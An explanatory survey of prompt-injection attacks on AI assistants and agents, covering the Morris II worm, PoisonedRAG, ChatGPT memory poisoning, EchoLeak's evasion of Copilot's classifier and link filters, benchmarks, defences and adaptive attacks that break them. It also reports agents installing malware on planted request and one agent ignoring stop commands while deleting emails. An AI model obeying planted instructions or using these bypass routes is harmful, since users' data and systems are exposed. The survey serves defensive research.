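A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. In March 2024, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described a worm made of text, named Morris II after the first internet worm, from 1988. It targets email assistants that reply automatically and look up old emails for background.

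Suppose the attacker emails Alice, whose assistant stores the message. Later Bob emails Alice about something else. Her assistant retrieves a few stored emails, including the attacker's, and writes a reply. The planted text makes the model put two things in this reply: a copy of the planted text, and email addresses and phone numbers from Alice's other messages. Bob's assistant stores the reply, so the next person who writes to Bob may get a copy too. If *G* is the model, *x* the planted text, and *w* and *y* the text around it, the attacker needs

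*G*(*w* ‖ *x* ‖ *y*) = payload ‖ *x*

where the payload is the stolen data. In this version the data goes to Bob, not to the attacker, who would have to write to Alice again to collect it. Another version hides the instructions in an image and makes the assistant forward the email at once, without waiting for a new message.

Cohen and colleagues tested the worm on an email program they had written themselves, using 50 real emails from one author's account. For each of the 25 received emails, they had the assistant write a reply while the worm sat in a database with the 49 others. They varied the number of emails the assistant retrieved. The results for Google's Gemini Pro were as follows, with an added column for how often the worm would turn up if the assistant picked emails at random:

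| Emails retrieved | Worm retrieved, random picks | Worm retrieved, measured | Copying and theft succeed, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 15 | 10–30% | 5–10% | 100% |
| 20 to 30 | 40–60% | 20–60% | 40–80% |
| 35 to 50 | 70–100% | 65–100% | 0–30% |

The worm spreads only if the assistant retrieves it and the model then copies it, so the rate of spread is the product of the last two columns. Retrieving more emails makes the worm more likely to be included but harder for the model to copy exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate that, in the middle range, it spreads once in every two to five emails. If the lowest retrieval rate is paired with the highest copying rate, and the highest retrieval rate with the lowest copying rate, the products are 16% and 24%, which is closer to one in four to six.

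The column for random picks shows that when few emails were retrieved, the worm was among them less often than it would have been by chance. It was retrieved because the database was tiny. In a mailbox of 10,000 emails, 15 random picks would include the worm 0.15% of the time.

Cohen and colleagues kept the worm away from existing products and informed OpenAI and Google. They revised the paper in January 2025 to measure how the worm performs as it passes through several assistants in turn, and added a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless messages.

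### Poisoned retrieval collections

An attacker can do much better than chance by writing text that the search is likely to pick. Many assistants convert the question *q* and every stored document *d* into lists of numbers, *e*(*q*) and *e*(*d*), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then retrieve the *k* documents most similar to the question, often measuring similarity by the dot product *e*(*q*) · *e*(*d*).

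PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues published in February 2024, exploits this calculation. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then writes passages in two parts. One part makes the search pick the passage, and it can be the question itself, since no text is more similar to it. The other is a short text supporting the false answer. With five such passages per question in a collection of millions, the model gave the attacker's answer about 90% of the time.

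The system retrieved only five passages for each question, so an attacker who added five poisoned passages to a collection of millions could supply everything it retrieved. A large collection therefore gives little protection against text written for a particular question. The attacker still has to guess the question and add text to the collection. Adding text is easy with a public wiki or a mailbox and harder with a company's internal manuals.

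These passages can state something false without containing any instruction. This makes PoisonedRAG a form of data poisoning at the time of use, and a filter that looks for commands would miss such passages.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tests planted instructions that email and document assistants must first retrieve. One planted text makes the assistant answer "yes" to a question and includes a warning that all the other documents are poisoned. Another, modelled on Morris II, makes the assistant include a section with the attacker's link in every email it drafts.

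### False memories in ChatGPT

The attacks on Copilot and Slack AI stop stealing data when the conversation ends. In September 2024, Rehberger's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, published on Embrace The Red, showed how to continue the theft after that point.

ChatGPT had recently gained a memory, a store of notes about the user that it adds to later conversations. Rehberger found that a web page could make ChatGPT save a note of the attacker's choosing. He used this to save an instruction to include an image from his server in every answer and put the conversation into the image's address. The image could be invisible, and from then on his server received everything the user typed and every reply, even in new conversations unrelated to the web page.

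OpenAI had partly blocked the image channel in December 2023 by checking whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran in the user's app, and only the web version had it. The iPhone app lacked the check, as did the Mac and Android apps that came out in 2024. When Rehberger reported in May that web pages could plant memories, OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. In June he sent a demonstration of the continuous theft, and in September OpenAI fixed the Mac app.

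As with Copilot, the fix restricted how data could be sent out. A web page could still write false memories, and the address check still let small amounts of information through. Rehberger demonstrated the theft on video and doesn't claim that anyone had used it against real users.

### Gemini for Workspace and the fake warning

Martin and Yeung (2024), in *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, showed that an attacker doesn't need the assistant to send data out if the user can be tricked into handing it over. The two HiddenLayer researchers sent themselves an email with instructions in white text, then asked the Gemini assistant in Google's office products about it. Gemini produced a warning that the user's password was compromised, with the address of a fake Google page for changing it.

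The planted text began with the kind of markers that separate messages in a model's input, followed by a claim that it came from the system. Martin and Yeung say the markers aren't essential but often make an injection much stronger.

They also put instructions in the speaker notes of a presentation. Gemini summarises a presentation automatically when the user opens the sidebar, so the user saw the altered summary without asking for it. In Google Drive, they shared a document containing instructions from one account with another. When its title was unrelated to the user's question, Gemini only suggested summarising it. After they renamed it to match the question, Gemini retrieved it and followed its instructions. An attacker could reach a stranger's assistant this way by sharing a file whose title matched a question the stranger asked.

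Google marked the report on the Gmail attack "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and gave a similar answer about the presentation. Another researcher later used white text in an email to make Gemini produce the same kind of fake warning, according to iTnews' *Google Gemini for Workspace vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*. Google has since described resistance to indirect prompt injection as critical to Workspace's security and says it searches continuously for new attacks, which is hard to reconcile with calling the results intended behaviour in 2024.

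### Claude and the downloaded program

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which lets its model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots, controlling the mouse and keyboard, and running commands. Within days, Rehberger got Claude to install malware, as he describes in Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*.

Rehberger made a web page with a one-sentence request to download and run a "support tool". Claude clicked the link and, as Willison noted, worked out that it had to change the file's permissions before the program would run. The program then connected the computer to a server from which an attacker could control it. *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use* (Martin, 2024) reported another injection against the same system that week.

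The attacker here needs the model only once, to run the injected command. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which breaks prompt injection cases down into the stages of a malware attack, points out that ordinary malware then provides remote control and persistent access. Closing the model's outbound channels afterwards would not stop the attacker, because the malware has its own.

Rehberger presented this as an educational demonstration of a test version. The computer and the control server were both part of his experiment.

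### Hidden text for search engines

In December 2024 the *Guardian* tested ChatGPT's new search function, which reads and summarises web pages. According to heise online's *Hidden hints on websites can poison ChatGPT Search*, the test used a fake page of reviews for a camera. When the page contained hidden instructions to assess the camera favourably, ChatGPT did so, even though the visible reviews were negative.

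This attack is meant only to change the answer, so it needs neither private data nor a way to send data out. It's also the attack that honest-looking businesses have the clearest motive to use, because sellers already spend money to appear higher in search results. The *Guardian*'s test used a fake page, though, and doesn't show how many real sellers do this.

Tenable (2025), a security company, found a way to make such pages harder to discover. Its website served the page with hidden instructions only to visitors with the technical signature of ChatGPT's search program, and showed everyone else a harmless page. A person who checked ChatGPT's source would therefore find nothing wrong. Tenable had asked OpenAI for a security contact in December 2024, and there was still no fix when it published its advisory.

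### EchoLeak: the same theft without a click

In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It followed the same five steps as Rehberger's 2024 attack, but Aim's researchers had to get past each of the defences Microsoft had added.

Copilot now had a classifier that looked for prompt injections in incoming email, but it didn't flag the researchers' instructions, which were worded as if meant for the human recipient and didn't mention AI. An attacker could make Copilot likely to retrieve the email by writing a long one that covered many topics an employee might ask about. Copilot also removed links to outside websites from its answers, but not links written in a less common notation. The same notation worked for images, which the browser loads without a click. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved sites, so the researchers sent the image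 request through a Microsoft service that was on the list and would fetch the attacker's address.

The victim therefore only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question after the email arrived. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had affected no customers. EchoLeak shows that trying to stop data from leaving is a weak defence to rely on. Copilot had seemingly stopped displaying Rehberger's links by July 2024, but within a year another team had found a way to send data out through a service that Microsoft trusted.

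### Worms and agents in 2026

Planted text can do more through an agent than through an email assistant. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes an attack on Google's assistant that began with a calendar invitation and ended with the attacker controlling devices in the victim's home and covertly spying through Zoom. It also lists AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that spreads between coding assistants through shared code repositories. Two of the three AI worms it covers reached five stages of a malware attack, more than any other type of case.

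*AgentWorm* (2026) tests a worm on OpenClaw, a system for running agents that stay active for long periods and have broad access to the user's computer. The paper dismisses Morris II as an attack on a simplified email assistant in a "toy" setting. It also says that earlier worms spread over only one hop and stop when the assistant retrieves different documents. The criticism of the setting is fair, though Cohen and colleagues chose that setting deliberately. The claim about a single hop is less fair, because their revised paper measured several hops. Using the real architecture of a widely available system is still a clear advance on using a home-made email program, but *AgentWorm*, like Morris II, describes a research attack and not an outbreak.

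*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days. The attacks ranged from exploiting Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages, to poisoning agents' memory. Manifold Security found that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Claude for Chrome waits for a click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check whether the click came from a person, and six lines of code were enough to forge one. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, Claude read the data without notifying them.

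The attacker forges a click rather than planting text, so this isn't strictly indirect prompt injection. The victim must also have installed the malicious extension. As in the Copilot attack, the software acts with the user's permissions on a request the user didn't make. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would still be vulnerable, because the flaw is in the program around it.

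Work on memory attacks in 2026 has moved from planted instructions to planted facts. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a demonstration by the security company Forcepoint on a travel assistant that remembers booking advice. The attacker makes a web page that looks like an official travel notice and hides text in it. A browser tool downloads the page, and another program extracts the visible and hidden text together as plain text, so the model can't tell which part a person would have seen. The assistant saves the hidden part as useful information. When the user later asks for travel advice, the assistant recommends the attacker's fake booking company.

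OpenAI's 2024 fix for the Mac app wouldn't help here, because this attack doesn't send data out of the assistant. The false memory is also harder to spot than Rehberger's, which told ChatGPT to send every conversation to an unknown server. The name of a booking company looks like something the user might have wanted to save. Forcepoint warns that such a memory could resurface months later, when the user is unlikely to connect the bad advice with the page. ITPro's report gives no success rate and mentions no victims.

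## Testing and defending agents that read untrusted text

The attacks on Copilot and Slack AI showed that planted text can take over an assistant, but not how often this would happen or how much a defence would help. In 2024 two teams built benchmarks to measure both for agents. Each benchmark gives an agent an ordinary job, lets it read something that contains an attacker's instruction, and checks whether the agent follows it.

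### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each of 17 user tasks with each of 62 attacker instructions, giving 1,054 test cases. Every task requires a tool that returns text an outsider could have written, such as a product review, a shared note or an email. Of the attacker instructions, 30 harm the user directly, for example by unlocking the front door, and 32 steal data and email it to the attacker.

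InjecAgent simulates only a small part of an agent's work. Each test begins after a tool has returned the planted text, and the attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool. In data-theft tests, the agent must also send the stolen data, which GPT-4 generates, to the attacker. An agent based on GPT-4 failed 24% of the tests, or 47% when the planted text began with a stock phrase about ignoring earlier instructions. The same phrase lowered the failure rate for Claude 2 from 11% to 3%, perhaps because that model had learned to reject text containing it. InjecAgent doesn't measure whether the agent finishes the user's task.

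AgentDojo, which Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, released in June 2024, runs the whole job. It simulates an office, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 74 tools between them. The agent has to choose its own tools, and some tasks need as many as 18 calls. In one office test, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while the planted text asks for a security code from the user's inbox. Pairing the user tasks with the injected tasks in each environment gives

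40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 test cases

A short program then checks the state of the simulated environment, for instance whether an email with the code has gone out. The team did not use a language model as the judge, because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

AgentDojo has three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
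- **Utility under attack** is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task despite the planted text.
- **Targeted attack success** is the share in which it does what the attacker wanted.

GPT-4o scored 69%, 50% and 48%. Command R+, a weaker model, scored 25%, 25% and 1%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because a weak agent often fails at the attacker's task too. Claude 3 Opus was an exception, with a benign utility of 67% and an attack success rate of only 11%.

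The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the planted text. Three phrasings from earlier work succeeded less than 6% of the time against GPT-4o. The team's own phrasing, which presents the injected task as an important message from the user, succeeded 48% of the time. Addressing the message to the wrong user or the wrong model cut its success rate by about half.

Researchers still use AgentDojo, which now has over 900 combinations of tasks, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). *StepGuard* (2026) explains that a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties. A defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction it reads would therefore do badly on AgentDyn.

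### Why attack success isn't enough

Suppose a benchmark has ten user tasks and five injected tasks, and so 50 test cases with an attack. Four invented agents get these results:

| Agent | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7 of 10 | 25 of 50 | 24 of 50 |
| Refuses everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Stops when it detects an attack | 7 of 10 | 10 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
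| Ignores the attack and carries on | 7 of 10 | 33 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

The agent that refuses everything gets a perfect score if we count only successful attacks. Counting the tasks done without an attack shows that it is useless, but doesn't distinguish between the last two agents. Only the middle column shows that someone could disable the third agent by sending it suspicious text.

In AgentDojo's tests, a detector that stopped GPT-4o whenever it found a suspected injection reduced the attack success rate to 8%. It also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under attack from 50% to 21%.

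### Pop-ups aimed at computer-using agents

Some agents work from screenshots and click on what they see. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (November 2024), Zhang, Yu and Yang put pop-ups on the screens of such agents in two existing test environments. Each pop-up had a short headline and told the agent where to click. Across five leading models, agents clicked on the pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps in which it appeared, and they completed 47% fewer tasks.

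The 86% is a share of steps, not tasks. Clicking had no effect in the experiment, so an agent could click the same pop-up repeatedly until it ran out of steps. A real attacker might need only one click to install malware, so even a low rate per step can be dangerous over a long task.

The default attack also assumed that the attacker knew the user's request, which an advertiser normally wouldn't, and repeated it in the pop-up's headline. When a language model had to guess the request from the rest of the screen, the click rates in three set-ups fell from 93% to 54%, from 92% to 34% and from 62% to 8%. Simple defences reduced clicks less. Labelling the pop-up as an advertisement lowered the highest rate from 93% to 67%, and telling the agent to ignore pop-ups didn't solve the problem either.

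### The LLMail-Inject contest

In both benchmarks, a few researchers wrote the attacks in advance. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which anyone could write attacks. Researchers at Microsoft and other institutions opened it on 9 December 2024. Contestants sent an email to a simulated assistant. To succeed, the email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past a defence, and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Contestants knew how the defences worked. They couldn't see the assistant's answers, but they learned which stages each email had passed.

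The main phase lasted until 3 February 2025 and drew 370,724 submissions from 292 teams. Fewer than 1% of submissions passed every stage. The defences look much weaker if we count teams instead, because a team could keep trying. The middle column below covers the level where the attacker had to steal a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The last column shows the average over all levels for only the teams that eventually succeeded.

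| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Submissions before first success |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 |
| Marking untrusted text | 53% | not reported |
| Probe on the model's activations | 44% | 159 |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 |
| All combined | 17% | not reported |

The averages in the last column hide wide differences, since a few teams needed thousands of attempts.

Attackers also faced a trade-off between controlling the assistant and avoiding detection. About 19% of the emails that a defence flagged would have made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 4% of undetected emails. In another round in March and April 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. Nobody then beat all the defences combined on GPT-4o-mini.

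### Training and prompting the model to ignore planted instructions

In a defence called spotlighting, the application puts untrusted text between unusual markers, or replaces every space in it with a special string, and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text. An attacker may be able to fake an end marker but can't easily remove a string that appears throughout the text. However, the model may still follow the marked instructions, and the marks can also make the text hard to read. In the contest, almost no attack succeeded on the small model Phi-3 when it had to read many marked emails, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect it could no longer process them properly.

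A related defense, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. With it, GPT-4o completed 86% of AgentDojo tasks when there was no attack, up from 69%, perhaps because the reminder helped the agent stay on task. However, 28% of attacks still succeeded.

Developers can also train the model to rank instructions by source. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, from April 2024, puts the system prompt first, then the user's messages, and text from tools last. The model learns this ranking from examples, so an unfamiliar attack can still get through, especially if the planted text imitates a higher-ranking source.

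StruQ, short for "structured queries", formats the instructions and the data as separate parts of the input and trains the model to follow only the instructions. For each training example, the developer takes a clean document *d* and a good action *a*, then adds an injection to make a contaminated document *d*′. In the notation used earlier for the financial assistant, training raises

p(*a* | *s* ‖ *u* ‖ *d*′)

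so that the model acts as if the injection weren't there. SecAlign and its successor Meta SecAlign use preference training instead. They show the model both *a* and the action the attacker wanted, and train it to make *a* more likely than the other. In both methods, the model's resistance depends on which injections it saw in training.

### Detectors

A detector checks untrusted text before the agent uses it. Most detectors are small classifiers trained on known attacks, which are hard to distinguish from ordinary emails because those are also full of instructions. A request to send someone a confirmation may be an attack in one mailbox and normal business in another. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested detectors on contest emails that had made the assistant call its tool. The text classifiers caught 60% to 68% of those from the main phase. A language model acting as judge caught 99.4%, but running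 a second large model on every email is expensive.

MELON checks the agent's behaviour by running it once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, such as summarising the text. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the text and not from the user. The second run adds computation, and MELON can also block legitimate calls that depend on what the agent has read.

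In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much usefulness agents lose under many of these defences. The figures below are for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on AgentDojo. Attack success and utility under attack are averages over five fixed attacks.

| Defence | Attack success | Utility under attack | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
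| Prompt sandwiching | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |

The two classifiers seem to have no downside until someone attacks, when they discard the whole email or document, including the part the user needs. Small differences in the last column mean little because it covers only 97 tasks.

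### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

CaMeL, the last entry in that table, plans an agent's actions before any model reads untrusted text, rather than trying to recognise attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward the latest invoice to their accountant. One model sees only this request and writes a short program that finds the latest invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email. Another model reads the invoice if necessary, but it has no tools. Text planted in the invoice can't add a step to the program because the program is already complete.

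AgentDojo had tested a simpler version of this idea, in which GPT-4o chose its tools before reading any untrusted text. An agent that only has to summarise emails would then have no tool for sending them. The defence reduced attack success to 7.5%. However, in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's.

Planning in advance doesn't work when the agent must read something to find out what to do, as when a user asks it to carry out the requests in a colleague's email. Isolation also can't stop planted text from changing the content of an answer. If text in a hotel's listing causes the model to rank that hotel first, the program will run exactly as planned and recommend the wrong hotel. CaMeL also lowered the utility of two small models. Qwen3-4B lost about seven points under attack and four without an attack, while Llama 3.1 8B lost about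 five points under attack and none without one.

Under Meta's "Rule of Two", from October 2025, designers should give an agent working without human supervision no more than two of these properties within one session: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but also covers harmful actions that don't send data out, such as deleting files. An assistant that reads a user's mail, including mail from strangers, would need human approval before replying. The rule limits the damage but doesn't make the agent's answers trustworthy, because an agent with only two of the properties can still show its user a fake security warning.

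### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions tested twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers argue that those rates were low because the developers had used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks that weren't designed for the defence.

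Their own attacks ran in a loop. A program proposed several attack texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best ones to write new candidates. Some versions trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, while others had a language model rewrite the most promising texts. The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. These were the results of the automated attacks on defences against planted instructions:

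| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | over 95% |
| StruQ | every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor (detectors) | over 90% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 71% |
| MELON | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of how it works |

The attack on MELON relies on knowing how the defence works. MELON runs the agent a second time with a request for a summary, so an attacker can write an instruction that applies only when the agent isn't summarising. The malicious call then appears only in the first run. Against the data-marking defences, the planted text could present the attacker's task as a necessary step towards the user's, so emphasising the user's request didn't help.

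On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a large computing budget and, when attacking detectors, the detector's confidence scores. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much that would cost a criminal. They tested each published defence separately, although they also report getting past combinations of detectors. The contest attackers saw much less and had five weeks, so their result against all defences combined doesn't directly contradict these findings. None of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested restricts the agent's plan as CaMeL does. CaMeL's low figures come from fixed attacks, so they don't show how well it would withstand the same effort.

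As with defences against adversarial examples, passing a fixed test proves little. Debenedetti and colleagues had said as much when they released AgentDojo, which they designed so that others could add new attacks. Many developers used the attacks that came with it. Meta SecAlign is the clearest example of the result:

| Test of Meta SecAlign | Attack success |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 2% |
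| Emails from LLMail-Inject, replayed | 32% |
| AgentDojo, search by Nasr and colleagues | 96% |
| AgentDojo, search by He and colleagues | 12.5% |

The last figure looks contradictory because that test used a version of the defence with only 8 billion parameters and a small attacking model. Even without the defence, the same search succeeded on only 17.5% of the tasks. A low success rate can mean that the defence is strong, the attacker is weak or the agent is too limited to carry out the attacker's instructions.

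Abdelnabi and colleagues found a similar gap between tests for GPT-5. Attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on existing agent benchmarks, but 22.8% of the time with emails replayed from a contest, which nobody had adapted to GPT-5.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

If fixed attacks are too easy, developers can generate new ones and train the agent to resist them. They commonly train an attacking model by reinforcement learning, save every injection that works, and retrain the agent on the collection. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported that a larger collection doesn't necessarily produce a safer agent.

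Researchers ran two published attack generators against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks from AgentDyn. PISmith produced working injections for 69% of the tasks, 7,132 in total, while RL-Hammer produced them for 33%, 4,282 in total. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to retrain a separate copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies against three unfamiliar attacks on 40 AgentDojo test cases. The most successful attack hijacked the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's.

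Repetition probably explains this. Once a generator finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it gets the same reward for using the trick again. Both generators have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

To measure variety of technique, the team had a language model describe how each injection works, reduced the descriptions to a small set of recurring techniques, and checked how well this set explained attacks from another source. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's collection levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving early. Their own generator, PIPETTE, adds a reward for new techniques:

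reward = *S* × (1 − *E*)

where *S* is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise, and *E* is how fully the techniques found so far explain it. An attack that works by a familiar trick earns almost nothing extra, however original its wording. PIPETTE's collection reached about 0.60. Retraining on it in the same way lowered the worst result from 27.5% to 20%.

The evidence that more attacks can make an agent less safe is thin, though. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, points out that 47.5% against 27.5% means 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The team had also chosen the 40 test cases because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. PISmith's collection also gave the worse result in two of the other three comparisons and the better result in one, but those differences were only one or two tasks. It's safer to conclude that the number of successful attacks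 in a training set is a poor measure of its value.

Outsiders can't easily check whether commercial developers have the same problem. According to *AutoPI* (2026), Google's tests of Gemini 4 reward new manipulation techniques, but the company hasn't published figures for how many techniques the tests cover.

### How vulnerable are agents in 2026?

PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each planned action serves the user's request, and scores individual tokens as well as the final outcome. A token gets a higher score if the model would be more likely to write it when told to ignore the injection than when told to obey it. This is meant to stop the agent from learning that giving up on the task is the safest response. On Qwen3-4B, benign utility rose slightly, from 61.9% to 65.0%.

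The team then tested larger open models with a search that tried up to 248 injections on each of the 40 test cases. The team counted a case as broken if any injection worked.

| Agent | Cases broken within 248 attempts |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD, another training method | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with PIPETTE | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with its built-in instruction hierarchy | 92.5% |
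| GPT-OSS-20B with PIPETTE | 10% |

GPT-OSS-20B completed the user's task in 85% of these tests even without PIPETTE. Since the attacker succeeded in 92.5%, the agent must have completed both the user's task and the attacker's in at least 77.5%. A user who saw the requested work finished would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

PIPETTE needs a harder test than the one that produced its low figures. The search used in that test learned from the agent's responses, but it relied on a small attacking model and had no instructions about how PIPETTE works. Meta SecAlign also did fairly well against this search, even though Nasr and colleagues had broken Meta SecAlign long before with a stronger search.

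To test newer commercial models, Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new emails based on techniques from the contest. Without any revision after failures, 90 of them (18%) worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) on GPT-5.2. These rates are for single attempts, so they aren't comparable with the results for 248 attempts, and the team says they don't measure either model's maximum vulnerability.

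## Did attacks grow in 2024, and have they grown since?

"Attacks on AI" can mean research papers that describe attacks, vulnerabilities disclosed in products, recorded incidents, or attacks on real users. All four may have grown, but one can grow without the others. Researchers can write dozens of papers about a method no criminal ever uses, and attacks on real users can go unrecorded for years.

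### Papers and disclosed vulnerabilities

In their 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues report more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning on arXiv, the main preprint website for computer science, from 2021 to July 2024. If the count includes all of 2021, the average is about 260 papers a month over 43 months.

The field is clearly large, but finding out whether researchers published more in 2024 than in 2023 requires separate counts for the two years, because a running total can only go up. The same report's summary states that the sophistication and impact of attacks "have been increasing steadily", but it gives no figures.

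Disclosed vulnerabilities are harder to count than papers because the affected companies help decide what counts as a vulnerability. In 2024 Microsoft initially rated the invisible characters in Copilot's links as low severity, OpenAI treated planted memories in ChatGPT as a model safety issue, and Google called the fake password warning in Gemini intended behaviour. All three attacks worked, but a count of the flaws that companies accepted as security problems could have missed them. That count would also rise if companies became more willing to accept such reports.

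The number of disclosures also depends on how a few researchers spend their time. One person, Johann Rehberger, published the attacks on Copilot, on ChatGPT's memory and on Claude's computer use. Several of the features he and others attacked were new that year, so nobody could have reported flaws in them earlier. Disclosures could therefore have risen in 2024 even if products were no easier to attack than in 2023.

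### Recorded incidents

The most quoted figures on incidents come from the AI Incident Database, the public collection that Apruzzese and colleagues searched for gradient attacks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Until 2022 it recorded fewer than 100 a year.

The rise is too large to be chance, but most of these incidents aren't attacks on models. The database includes any case where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI describes three examples from 2025. In the first, the chatbot Grok praised Hitler after an update had relaxed its safety filters. In the second, fraudsters used deepfakes of a Chinese actor to get money from his fans. In the third, fake shopping sites copied a bankrupt American retailer, and AI tools let scammers make such sites quickly. The first was mainly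 a failure by the chatbot's owner, and the other two were crimes that people committed against other people using AI.

Human editors check each submission to the AI Incident Database. This makes the records more reliable but slows down additions, and the coverage leans towards English-language media and well-publicised cases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. It recorded 435 in January 2026. Its six-month average was 326 a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

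Stanford HAI points out that both collections show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both depend heavily on journalists and both counts go up if newspapers give more space to AI.

The yearly totals also keep changing, so neither the 233 for 2024 nor the figure for 2025 is final. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a blog post for the database, lists 148 incidents that the editors added from May to July 2026. At least four date from 2024, including the arrest of a Florida crab fisherman after an allegedly false facial recognition match.

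What one editor chooses to investigate can also affect the numbers. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, looked more closely at the local press and then worked backwards in time. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

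### Which incidents are attacks on a model?

Atherton sorted the 148 incidents into ten groups. The largest are scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and political influence operations, with 25. Only 11 are in the group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, which also includes incidents that weren't attacks on AI. In one, an agent malfunctioned and tried to delete its user's emails despite commands to stop. In another, a language model reportedly ran a ransomware operation, which is an attack using AI.

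At least two of the 11 are attacks on a model:

- In May 2026 someone hid instructions in a petition to a Brazilian labour court, reportedly to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu.
- The same month, a user of the social network X reportedly sent a prompt in Morse code that got a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

Meta's AI support bot reportedly enabled people to take over well-known Instagram accounts. This may be a third such incident, but it's unclear from the title whether they had to trick the bot.

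The Morse code case is one of the few in which someone reportedly lost money because an attacker manipulated a language model. The method resembles the Base64 jailbreaks of 2023.

The count of 11 incidents may be too low, because attacks on predictive AI can end up in other groups. For example, the scam group includes a case from Ahmedabad, India, where fraudsters reportedly used deepfakes to change the phone number linked to a businessman's record in the national identity system. This was an evasion attack in the broad sense if the deepfakes fooled an automatic face check, but not an attack on AI if they fooled a clerk.

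MIT's AI Incident Tracker could in principle separate security incidents from the rest. It uses a language model to read the reports in the AI Incident Database and assign each incident to one of seven risk domains and 24 subdomains. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) gives no count of security incidents, but it does test how reliable the labels are.

Two experts classified ten incidents independently, then agreed on the right answers. The project compared those answers with the answers of eight language models. On the subdomains, the best models matched the agreed answers slightly less often than the experts had initially matched each other. With only ten incidents, changing one label moves the score by ten percentage points, so MIT does not treat the gap as meaningful.

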